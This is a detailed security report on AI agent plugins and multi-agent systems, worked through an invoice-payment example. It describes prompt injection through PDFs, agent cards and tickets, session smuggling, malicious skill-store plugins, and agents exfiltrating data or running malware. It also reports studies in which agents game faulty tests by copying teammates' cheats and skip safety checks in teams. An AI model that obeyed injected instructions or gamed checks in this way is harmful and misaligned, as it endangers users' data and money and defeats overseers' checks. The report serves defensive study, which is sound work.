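In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers that anyone on the internet could reach in July 2026, sent test requests to 414 of them and found 68 reportable flaws. Some servers let an outsider slip database commands into an ordinary request. Others would fetch any address they received, including the internal address where a cloud provider hands out credentials. Padilla inferred one such flaw from a response that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, which is suggestive but indirect evidence. Outsiders can check only 19 of the findings so far, because the other 49 are under embargo while developers fix them.

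Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth. Many of those may have used another kind of login, since Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers in which only 40.55% had no authentication at all.

Searching a database of known vulnerabilities is a sensible check, but a clean result is weak evidence that a plugin is safe. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) could validate only 24 entries, 14 of them critical, and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 53 across 45 servers. Tens of thousands of servers exist, and most have probably never had a security review.

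### How common are bad plugins?

Estimates of the share of risky or malicious skills in skill stores range from 0.16% to 26%, largely because researchers count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) flags 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 as potentially risky, but its detection patterns can't show whether an attacker or a careless developer wrote them. The collection leaves out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, and malicious skills were probably over-represented among them.

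In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to 98,380 skills gathered from two registries in January 2026. They used pattern matching and a language model to narrow these to 4,287. They ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers independently examined those and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. A single actor was behind 54.1% of the confirmed skills. The registries removed all 157.

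Few of these are likely to be false alarms. The team reports 99.6% precision, though half the skills in its test set were malicious, a far higher share than in any store. Missed malicious skills are a bigger problem. When reviewers re-examined 413 candidates that the sandbox run had not confirmed, they found that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired within 60 seconds. The same rate across all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would mean about 3,850 skills with dormant triggers. If a quarter of those were malicious, the true total would be about 1,100.

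In a larger search, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 134,934 skills and found 82 that hid a malicious payload inside useful functions. Others were undisguised and openly contained words like "stealer".

Reviewers also need to judge how much access a plugin has, not only whether it is malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) treats intent and exposure as separate properties, because a well-meant skill can still have far more access than its job requires. The parser had this problem when it ran on its old shared account.

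### What scanners miss

Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on the same 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they treated as harmless. Of the malicious skills, 703 came from real marketplaces. A language model generated most of the rest, and the researchers kept only those that behaved harmfully in a sandbox. Four of the scanners show the trade-off.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, all 3,944 | Malicious skills caught, 703 real ones | Harmless skills flagged, of 4,000 |
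|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, scores very well on the real skills because 86.3% of them used the fake-prerequisite trick and two accounts published 81%. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. A company that relied on it would be safe from last winter's campaign but exposed to most others. Even scanners that use language models do worse when the attack is entirely in the instructions. AI-Infra-Guard's detection rate falls from 99.2% for malicious code to 74.8% for malicious instructions. Yet Liu and colleagues found that 84.2% of the problems in their confirmed skills were in the instruction file.

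The best scanner in the test, the full version of Sentry Skill Scanner, caught 98.4% of malicious skills and flagged 937 harmless ones. At those rates, in a store with 100,000 skills of which 160 are malicious (the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed), it would catch 157 of the malicious skills but also flag about 23,400 harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, so a store can't block everything the scanner flags. The scanner is still useful to a company choosing among five parsers, because the company can read whatever is flagged.

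Combining scanners helps less than one might hope. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. All three flagged the same skill only 0.69% of the time, and 81.9% of flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. NVIDIA makes one of the three, but the disagreement reflects poorly on all of them.

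*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) added human labels, which that comparison lacked, for a sample of 180 skills. Two experienced reviewers labelled the skills without seeing the scanner results and marked 69 as needing a closer look, which did not necessarily mean they were malicious. The scanners had caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of such skills. Among skills that no scanner flagged, the reviewers would have flagged about 24%. The sample came from a pool of 276 skills, so these rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

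ClawHub added automatic scanning after the February discoveries. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then found five harmful skills that were still available between February and May 2026. One had 22 MB of filler after its malicious instruction, which made the file too large for many scanners to process. Another, a financial adviser, fetched its product list from an outside website on every use and directed the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without changing the skill, so pinning the skill's version would not have helped. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them.

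### Taking the parser through the steps

The invoice company should first ask whether it needs the plugin. Some suppliers could send invoices as structured data, which needs no PDF parser. Others will keep emailing PDFs, so the company does need a parser, but only one that turns a file into text. If the product also fetches web pages or emails reports, the company would have to confine functions it doesn't need.

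The next choice is where to get the plugin. A public store offers the widest choice and the least assurance, and popularity is a poor guide. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of ClawHub skills had neither a star nor a comment, and postmark-mcp was in regular use when it became malicious. A private registry, the company's own store of approved copies, gives control over versions, but someone has to maintain it. Building the plugin makes sense when the job is small. I would not expect a finance team to write a PDF parser from scratch, but a developer can write a short program that uses an established open-source library. The company then has less code to read and no vendor's description to worry about. It still has to verify that the library comes from its real maintainers and keep up with their security fixes.

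The choice between a local and a remote server affects every later step. A local plugin runs on the company's machine, by default with the user's identity and access to the user's files, so it needs a sandbox, but the company can inspect and freeze its code. A remote plugin can't read local files unless an agent sends them, but its operator sees everything the agent sends and can change the program without notice. Padilla found that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later, which is another reason not to build a payment process on an unknown server. The parser handles suppliers' bank details and needs no network, so it should be local.

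The reviewer then compares the permissions the plugin requests with those the job requires. The parser needs only read access to one file, so any request for access to the mailbox or the command line is a reason to refuse it. The reviewer also reads the raw description text, including the description of each input, with invisible characters made visible. The company can then replace all of this text with its own line, such as "Converts one PDF to text."

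Pinning a plugin means installing one exact version and nothing newer. A version number alone is weak protection, because the publisher or an attacker may be able to replace the contents behind it. The fingerprint in the company's registry should therefore cover the package and every library it depends on. Remote plugins are harder to pin. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) notes that MCP has no version pinning for tool descriptions, so a server that passed an audit can behave differently later. The company can save a fingerprint of the tool list and disconnect the server if the list changes, but the server's operator can still alter the code behind an unchanged description.

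The approved fingerprint goes on an allow list, and the host blocks any plugin that isn't on it. The list should also name individual tools, since a plugin may offer ten when the agent needs one. It must be kept up to date because, as the Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns, outdated lists can leave agents with more access than anyone intended.

The parser then runs in a sandbox with no network connection. A small launcher outside uses the parser's five-minute token to fetch the PDF, passes the file in, collects the text and deletes the sandbox. The parser never holds a token. If a malicious PDF exploits a flaw in the library, the attacker controls a program that can read only one invoice and has no network access. Memory and time limits stop a malicious file from tying up the machine. A plugin that needs the network should be allowed to connect only to a short list of destinations,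 and Unit 42 recommends comparing its actual connections with its documentation.

For each update, someone reads the changes, which are usually much shorter than the full code, and runs the new version on a few hundred old invoices to compare the output. Waiting a week before installing an ordinary update gives others time to discover problems. Security fixes shouldn't wait, because attackers may work out the flaw from the fix, and a PDF parser regularly handles files from strangers. Tests won't reveal malicious code set to run next month, so the sandbox is still needed even for a version that passes.

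### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

Reviewing each plugin separately can miss dangers that arise from combining them. An agent is exposed to theft if it can read private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. An outsider then needs only a hidden instruction that tells the agent to find the data and send it, as in the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. Three good plugins may each supply one of these abilities, so that installing the third creates the risk. *MCPThreatHive* describes chains in which every tool is legitimate and the attack comes from combining them.

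Removing any one of the three elements blocks this kind of theft. Without private data there is nothing worth taking, and without strangers' text an outsider can't give the agent instructions, unless a plugin or an insider supplies them. The outbound channel is often the easiest to remove, but people tend to look only for the ability to send email. Stolen data can also leave in the address of a web page the agent requests, or of an image that the user's screen loads automatically. Search queries, calendar invitations and the reference line on a bank transfer can carry data out of the company too.

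The invoice company's mail agent has all three elements if it can read the whole accounts mailbox, open suppliers' emails and reply to them. The company could divide the work like this.

| Part | Private data | Strangers' text | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The one message it is processing | Yes | None |
| Invoice agent | Supplier records | Only fixed fields from the reader | None |
| Sender | An invoice number and a status | None | Set replies to the address on record |

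The reader starts afresh for each message, so an instruction in one supplier's email can't affect how it reads another's. It outputs a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount, a date and a bank account, and ordinary software rejects any field that doesn't fit its format. The reader doesn't write a free-text summary, because that could carry an injected instruction to the invoice agent. The sender fills in a template without using a language model.

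The split makes the system less flexible, so a clerk has to answer a supplier's unusual questions. If a task really needs all three elements in one agent, a person can approve each outgoing message after seeing the recipient and the full contents, although people who approve hundreds a day will stop reading them. The split protects only against data leaving, not against a forged account number.

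## Checking what other agents and tools say before acting on it

The mail agent's reader still passes on a forged account number, because it is supposed to output account numbers. The invoice agent and the payment agent then have to decide whether to act on another agent's message. Experiments suggest that many agents do this badly, and that agents can mislead one another even when nobody is attacking them.

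### Why an agent may obey a colleague

A stranger's instruction often carries signs that something is wrong. It appears in a document that should contain only an invoice, and it may demand urgent action. Those signs may disappear when another agent reads the instruction and sends on a request. The payment agent receives a short, orderly message from the invoice agent, in the same form as a legitimate request. It has been instructed to carry out such requests, and it can't see the PDF that led to this one.

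*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent could run commands on a test computer, and an attack succeeded if the agent installed the researchers' malware. The researchers wrote six malicious prompts and tried each up to three times per model.

| How the request reached the agent | Models that ran the malware | Prompts that worked, all models together |
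|---|---|---|
| Directly from the user | 17 of 18 | About 74% |
| Hidden in a document the agent looked up | 15 of 18 | About 58% |
| From another agent that had read the document | 18 of 18 | About 81% |

In the middle column, a model counts as failing if it ran the malware even once, so "18 of 18" means that every model did. The gap between the routes is smaller in the last column, which adds up the prompt-by-prompt results. It is widest for the models that resisted best. Claude 4 Opus ran the malware for two of the six prompts when they came from the user, one when they came from a document and five when they came from another agent. For Llama 4, the figures were zero, zero and four.

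Lupinacci and colleagues argue that their design isolates trust between agents because each agent's internal structure stayed the same, but the receiving agent's instructions and the message changed along with the sender. The new instructions told the agent that other agents would invoke it to complete operations, and its only job was to run commands, whereas in the document test it was answering a user's question. The calling agent also passed on the command without the pushy language around it, and that language may be what had prompted some models to refuse. A cleaner test would keep the instructions and the message fixed and change only the name of the sender.

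The remedy depends on the cause. If models defer to other agents because they are agents, developers could train them not to. If the cause is the job description, any agent that exists to carry out requests has the problem, and the company should make the job narrower. A follow-up test on three of the models supports narrowing the job. When the researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only for checking whether a machine responds on the network, the relayed attack failed on all three, because the receiving agent picked out the address it needed and dropped the rest. The attack worked on all three again with a file-search tool that can also start other programs.

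Better models have replaced all 18, and newer ones vary widely, as the tool-poisoning tests by Shaikh and Montaruli showed. Those tests measured whether models obeyed a plugin's description, not another agent's request, so neither study gives a rate for the payment agent. There is even less research on slower attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the system attacked and the speed of the attack. Only 9 of 144 entries concerned slow attacks on coordination between agents, on outside components or on governance.

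### Smuggled messages, poisoned cards and recruited agents

A2A lets a remote agent ask questions before it answers, which helps when a request is unclear. In October 2025, the Unit 42 team at Palo Alto Networks showed how a hostile agent can exploit this with a technique the team called agent session smuggling. After the client agent sends an ordinary request, the hostile agent keeps the session open, sends further messages containing instructions, and returns the expected answer at the end. Both sides remember the conversation, so the hostile agent can adapt each message to the last reply.

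Unit 42 built a financial assistant that asks a research assistant for market news. In one demonstration, the research assistant asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant's replies revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In another, the research assistant added processing requirements to the job, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

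Unit 42 does not consider this a flaw in A2A, because any protocol that keeps a conversation's context allows it. The risk is lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as at the invoice company, but rises when the payment agent asks a supplier's billing agent whether an invoice is still open.

A2A also lets a remote agent pause a task and ask for authorisation, and a client that is an agent can pass the request up the chain. A hostile agent could use this to ask for a login. According to Ghumare, under the specification the pause itself grants nothing, and a credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages in the task. Credentials should also travel over a separate channel, because each agent in the chain can read the messages that pass through it.

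An agent can attack through its agent card before anyone sends it a message. *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026 by Keysight, which sells security-testing products, simulates a hotel booking. A host agent collects and stores the cards of the remote agents it might use. When a user asks for a room, the host's software gives its model the stored cards, the list of tools and the request, which includes the user's name and payment card details. One agent card's description contained hostile instructions, and the model sent the whole booking to an attacker's address before passing it to the hotel agent as usual.

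The model reads every stored card, so a poisoned one might work even when the host picks a different agent. The host puts an outsider's text into the delegating agent's instructions, a weakness Cohen also identifies in *One Agent to Rule Them All*. Poisoned tool descriptions exploit the same weakness. Keysight shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate.

The third attack needs no hostile agent. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage IT requests, and its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work. Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, created a user account that could open tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in the description of one of that account's tickets.

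When an administrator asked a simple ticket-sorting agent to process a ticket containing planted text, the text led the agent to recruit a stronger agent that could read and change records. The stronger agent copied a confidential ticket into a low-privileged user's ticket. In other tests, agents emailed data out of the system and gave a user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

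The agents had the administrator's rights because, by default, they run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, not whoever wrote the ticket. ServiceNow told Costello that it intended this behaviour, and clarified its documentation. In November, The Hacker News (2025) quoted him as saying that it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior".

Under the overlap rule, the task grant would have stopped the copying. The administrator and the stronger agent may both read the confidential ticket, but sorting one ticket doesn't require reading another.

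| Attack | What it needs | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Session smuggling | A client agent that connects to a hostile or compromised agent, accepts several messages in one session, and discloses or acts without approval | Two demonstrations; Unit 42 had not seen it in a real attack |
| Poisoned agent card | A host that puts card text into its model's context unchanged, and a tool that can send data to any address | One simulation; Keysight reports no real case |
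| Recruiting a stronger agent | Discovery switched on, weak and strong agents in one team, tools that run unsupervised, and a privileged user who triggers the weak agent | Costello's own tests; AppOmni names no victim |

The ServiceNow case is the closest to ordinary practice, because Costello attacked a commercial product with its default settings for discovery and shared teams. A company that uses such a product may have the same settings without having chosen them.

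Unit 42 mainly recommends having a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a fixed prompt in the application or a phone notification. This would have caught the share purchase and the change of role, but not the leaked conversation, because the financial assistant disclosed it in ordinary replies.

Unit 42 also suggests "context grounding", in which software compares each incoming message with the user's original request and ends the session if the topic drifts. That should catch an attempt to buy shares when the user asked only for news. It is a weak defence for the invoice company, because a message with a thief's account number is still on topic.

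### When nobody is attacking

Agents can also pick up bad practices from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told them to report a faulty test and not to work around it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

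Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and marked any code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In another, a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid offers two explanations, which could both be true. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and they may learn from the record how to pass the test, even when the cheat was rejected.

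Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No label marked any work as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of contagion than it looks, because agents were not randomly assigned cheating neighbours. A problem that tempts one agent may tempt its neighbours too, and the problem clearly mattered, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The experiments with planted records are more convincing, because one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the main model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

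That model accounts for about 16,000 of the 20,111 agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A company therefore can't rely on a model's general reputation and has to test it in the team where it will work.

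All the tasks were programming problems, so applying the results to invoices takes some guesswork. Suppose ten copies of the payment agent share a log at month end. One copy can't pay a €24,000 invoice because of the €20,000 limit, so it splits the invoice into two payments, which the payment system accepts. The other copies could then treat splitting as the normal way to pay large invoices.

Vaid's results suggest some ways to prevent this.

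- The system should mark work as accepted only after checks that the agents can't see. An acceptance that relies on a visible, faulty check teaches the wrong lesson.
- Warnings should go out before acceptance. After an honest agent's warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled and 82% if it showed the cheat as accepted.
- Each invoice should get a fresh agent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time in the same conversation, against 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the old one's notes, the rate was 39%.

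Keeping rejected attempts out of the shared log also seems sensible, though Vaid didn't test it.

Agents in a team may also leave the checking to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal, but the program could not meet both, so the agents had to choose between them.

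Teams of agents chose the safer option less often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, so a model's gap on one task was a poor predictor of its gap on the other.

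Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. That figure may be too high, because the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's final result, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, the link was clear for only one of the five models.

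Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification from the manager plus a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system with the power to change any part of it. Even this only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. The study covers only Anthropic's models.

The invoice company needs to adapt this remedy, because an agent that can change anything is the kind of target least privilege is meant to avoid. It can make one component responsible for checking the whole payment against the original request, and let that component stop the payment but not change it. A named employee should be responsible for the outcome, since an agent can't be held accountable.

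### Seven controls, in order

The controls below build on one another. For example, a rule about who may call the payment agent is useless if the agent can't verify who is calling.

| Control | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the sender | An outsider posing as the invoice agent | A misled invoice agent with a genuine credential |
| Sign cards and messages | A forged card, or a message altered on the way | A false statement from the genuine signer |
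| Block replay | A genuine message that arrives a second time | A new message with the same false content |
| Restrict who may call whom | A weak agent recruiting a strong one | A bad request along a permitted route |
| Pass typed fields | Hidden instructions and invented explanations | A false value in the right format |
| Mark the origin of data | A stranger's claim passing as a verified fact | An error in a trusted source |
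| Let a policy engine decide | Any action that breaks a rule, whatever the model was led to do | A harmful action that satisfies every rule |

**Sender and signature.** The payment agent should identify the caller from the connection or the token, never from a name in the message text. A2A 1.0 defines a signature for agent cards. Software puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order, so that the same content always gives the same result, and signs it. The client puts the card into the same form and checks the signature against the publisher's public key.

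*A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes, however, that signing cards is optional under the specification, and that clients should verify a signature when there is one. An attacker can leave out the signature, so the company should reject unsigned cards. It also needs a list of accepted signers and a trusted source for their keys. The signature can include the address of the signer's keys, and a client that accepts any address will approve a card that an attacker signed with their own key.

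A card's signature doesn't cover the messages that follow. An encrypted connection protects a message between two machines, but if the message passes through a queue or a gateway, the payment agent needs a signature on the message itself to verify that the invoice agent wrote it. That signature doesn't show that the payment is legitimate, because the invoice agent could also sign an instruction to pay a thief's account.

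In a replay attack, an attacker records a genuine payment request and sends it again. Tyk's *A2A security* recommends tokens that expire quickly, carry a single-use identifier and work only for their original sender. Duplicates can also arrive without an attacker. Under A2A, Ghumare explains, an agent must attempt to deliver each task notification at least once and may deliver the same one twice, so the receiving software has to handle a repeat without acting twice. Remembering message identifiers won't catch every duplicate request, because a confused agent may write a new message about the same invoice. The payment system therefore still needs its rule against paying an invoice twice.

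The invoice company has a short list of which agents may call which others. The mail agent may call the invoice agent, the invoice agent may call the payment agent, and the payment agent may call no other agent inside the company. The software that carries the messages enforces the list. This would have stopped the ticket-sorting agent at ServiceNow. AppOmni similarly advises companies to put agents in separate teams according to their tasks.

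A2A doesn't define a standard registry or a fixed meaning for the skills on a card. Ghumare notes that matching a task to an agent therefore takes either a model or the company's own routing table. The routing table is safer, because no model has to read the cards. Knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to read the task. An agent should also give the same error for a forbidden task as for one that doesn't exist, so that outsiders can't find valid identifiers by guessing.

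Messages to the payment agent should have fixed, typed fields, like the reader's output, so that the poisoned PDF can't pass along "new bank details, confirmed by finance". Developers will be tempted to add a "notes" field for unusual cases, but a list of reason codes covers most of them, and any case that needs a written explanation should go to a clerk.

**Origin.** Software outside the model attaches a label to each value, such as "supplier PDF", "supplier database" or "clerk". If the model wrote the labels, a hijacked model could write "clerk" on anything. When an agent combines several values, the result should get the lowest trust level among them:

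trust(result) = min(trust(input 1), trust(input 2), …)

Anything the mail agent's model writes after reading the PDF is therefore treated as coming from the supplier, including a claim that finance confirmed the information. Under this rule, nearly everything soon carries the lowest trust label, so the company also needs defined ways to raise trust. For example, an account number from a PDF can be marked as verified if it matches the supplier database or a clerk confirms it.

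The policy engine makes the final decision, using the fields and their labels. For a payment, it can require that the invoice is unpaid, the amount is within the limits, a clerk has released the payment, and the account number matches the record. It should read the record directly from the supplier database, because a compromised database plugin could return a false number. If the account number doesn't match, whether because the supplier has changed banks or because of the poisoned PDF, the engine blocks the payment and an employee phones the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived.

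### Defences that separate instructions from data

Typed fields suit invoices, which all look much alike. An assistant that reads varied documents needs more freedom, and researchers have tried to stop it from following instructions in those documents. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups the existing defences by method. Scanners look for suspicious text before the model reads it. Architectural defences isolate untrusted parts of the system or keep untrusted data from controlling the sequence of steps. Auditing tools check the agent's actions against a policy.

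One way to implement the architectural approach is to have a model read only the clerk's request and write a plan, such as "fetch the invoice, extract the amount, compare it with the order, pay if they match". Ordinary software then carries out the plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the PDF and returns the amount. Text in the PDF can change the amount it returns but can't add a step to the plan.

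This approach works less well for tasks whose steps depend on what the document contains. For example, no one can plan how to "deal with whatever this supplier is asking for" before reading the email. The invoice company would lose little, since it pays every invoice in the same way, but a general office assistant could lose much of its usefulness.

Gao and colleagues propose AttnLocate, a system that monitors the model while it runs, without changing the agent's workflow. When a language model writes a tool call, its attention weights, the internal numbers that control how much it draws on each part of its input, tend to peak at the text that drove the decision. AttnLocate uses a trained detector to find that text, then looks up who supplied it and flags the call if that source lacks the authority for it. For example, a line in a PDF could affect a summary but not trigger a payment.

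Across ten agent configurations, AttnLocate caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. These figures measure detection rather than completed work, but they allow a rough estimate of the effect on invoice processing. An invoice takes four plugin calls. If each legitimate call has an independent 6.7% chance of a false alarm, about 24% of honest invoices (1 − 0.933⁴) would stop at least once, and a clerk would have to look at them. False alarms would probably cluster on certain suppliers' invoices, which would lower the figure, and the company could lower it further by applying the check only to the payment call.

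The detection rate is also less reassuring against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 6.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one of 20 escapes is 1 − 0.934²⁰, or about 74%. An attempt that escapes must still fool the agent, but emails cost almost nothing to send.

An attacker who knows how a detector works can also rewrite the text until it passes. The ServiceNow tests give a small example, since Costello's planted text got past the product's own protection. The AttnLocate figures don't measure this kind of adaptation, because they come from MCPTox and InjecAgent, two collections of attacks that predate the detector. Unit 42 cites research showing that attacks spread over several messages are much harder to defend against than single-message ones.

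AttnLocate also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that runs its own model can use it, but one that rents a model would need the provider to build it in. Before buying any defence of this kind, the invoice company should run a few hundred old invoices with and without it, and compare how many go through. It should also give a tester who knows the design several days to get past it.

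### What this does to the risk of a false payment

With a separate account for each plugin, the earlier estimate of the yearly chance of a fraudulent payment was 6.9%. It counted the payments plugin, which can send money directly, and a compromised parser that misleads the agents half the time. The mail and supplier-database plugins can pass on false information too. If the agents act on it half the time, each plugin's 2% chance of compromise adds a 1% risk, and the parser's 10% adds 5%:

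1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 8.8%.

The result depends heavily on how often the agents act on a false message.

| How often the agents act on false information from a compromised plugin | Yearly chance of a fraudulent payment |
|---|---|
| Always | 15.3% |
| Half the time | 8.8% |
| One time in ten | 3.4% |
| Never | 2.0% |

The top figure equals the risk with one shared account. If the agents accept everything they receive without checking it, giving each plugin its own login doesn't reduce the chance of a fraudulent payment, although it still limits what else an attacker can reach. The inputs are again invented, but the two risks would be equal for any set of compromise rates.

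Authentication, signing and replay protection don't move the company down this table, because the false information arrives through genuine agents with valid credentials. Typed fields help a little by removing the explanations that make a false value convincing. Most of the improvement comes from the origin labels and the policy engine. Once the engine takes the account number from the supplier database, a compromised parser can still cause a wrong amount, but the money goes to a real supplier. A thief gains nothing unless they control that supplier's account. The same rule covers forged PDFs from outsiders, which the table leaves out. To redirect the payment, a thief would then have to change the supplier's record, most easily by being or deceiving an employee who is allowed to edit it.

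## Preventing insiders from misusing agents

An employee who can edit supplier records can change an account number without a forged PDF, either directly or by asking an agent, and every credential used will be genuine. Since insiders already hold valid logins, the company has to limit how much any one person can do alone.

### How insiders misuse agents

| Kind of misuse | At the invoice company | Main control |
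|---|---|---|
| Asking a privileged agent for something the person may not do | A clerk with a €5,000 limit asks the payment agent to pay €12,000 | Checking the requester's own rights |
| Hiding behind the agent's name | A clerk has the invoice agent delete a supplier record, then blames a malfunction | Recording the person and the agent together |
| Building an agent on strong access and sharing it | The finance director connects an assistant to her own login and sends the department a link | Making a shared agent act with each user's rights |
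| Altering an agent's instructions or memory | An administrator adds a note that one supplier needs no checks | Review of the change by a second person |
| Using two agents to get round a two-person rule | One clerk has one agent prepare a payment and another approve it | Counting people, not agents |
| Careless use | A clerk gives an agent the whole mailbox because choosing folders takes too long | Narrow access by default |

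The overlap rule stops the €12,000 payment because it requires a check of the clerk's own rights. It doesn't stop the administrator, whose job includes editing the agent's memory. When the edited memory later lets a bad payment through, the administrator may be on holiday, and the payment record will name somebody else.

The finance director may only want to save her colleagues time, but anyone with the link can now spend up to her limit, and the payment system records the spending under her name. A dishonest builder could also have a shared agent ask colleagues for their passwords. NIST warns that elicitation, the MCP feature for asking a user for more input midway through a job, could be used this way. MCP's documentation warns against using it for sensitive information.

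Carelessness needs different remedies from dishonesty, because careless employees will usually accept a safe default that dishonest ones would try to get around. In TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks*, Rob Juncker of the security company Mimecast describes a business that gave marketing agents all its customer data and let them act without supervision. The agents emailed customer data to the wrong clients and copied competitors in on messages. Juncker doesn't name the business, so readers can't check the story.

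### The update agent and the firewall logs

An example in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance shows which controls prevent misuse and which only record it. An employee outside the privileged IT group hides a request to clear the firewall logs behind a routine request, and the update agent clears them. Firewall logs record network traffic, so deleting them could conceal an earlier theft.

The same guidance contains several controls that apply here. They work differently if the person asking is an administrator who may delete logs.

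| Control | If an ordinary employee asks | If an administrator asks |
|---|---|---|
| Check the caller against user groups | Stops the deletion | Allows it |
| Give the agent no write access to logs | Stops it | Stops it |
| Hold log deletions until a person approves | Stops it, if the approver refuses | Stops it, if the approver is someone else and refuses |
| Tell the agent never to delete logs | May stop it, but the model can err | The same |
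| Log and monitor the agent's actions | Records it, if the agent can't reach the record | Records it, if the administrator can't reach the record either |

Removing write access is the best choice, because an agent that installs patches has no need to change firewall logs. The company can still let administrators delete old logs through a separate process that requires a second person. Monitoring could prevent some of the damage if an alert paused the agent in time, but deleting a log takes seconds.

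### The public record and the Trellix survey

Published court cases in which an insider misused a company's own agent are hard to find. The closest cases involve people who allegedly asked an AI tool for advice.

The contractor Opexus, which hosted data for US federal agencies, dismissed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. According to Information Age's *Double trouble*, the company cut off Sohaib's access during the meeting but not Muneeb's, and Muneeb issued commands for the next 56 minutes. The indictment, as summarised in the Justice Department's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, alleges that he deleted about 96 databases and that, about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear system logs.

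A jury convicted Sohaib in May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. Muneeb signed a plea deal and then tried to withdraw it, according to Sims in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. These accounts don't suggest that the AI tool had access to Opexus's systems, but an agent with the update agent's permissions could have cleared the logs itself.

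In the second case, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. They allege that someone used a chatbot account associated with his spouse to ask about building and concealing such a device, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. The chatbot's alleged role was again to give advice.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that insiders rarely misuse agents. Companies often deal with dishonest staff privately, and when an insider successfully hides behind an agent's name, the misuse looks like a software fault.

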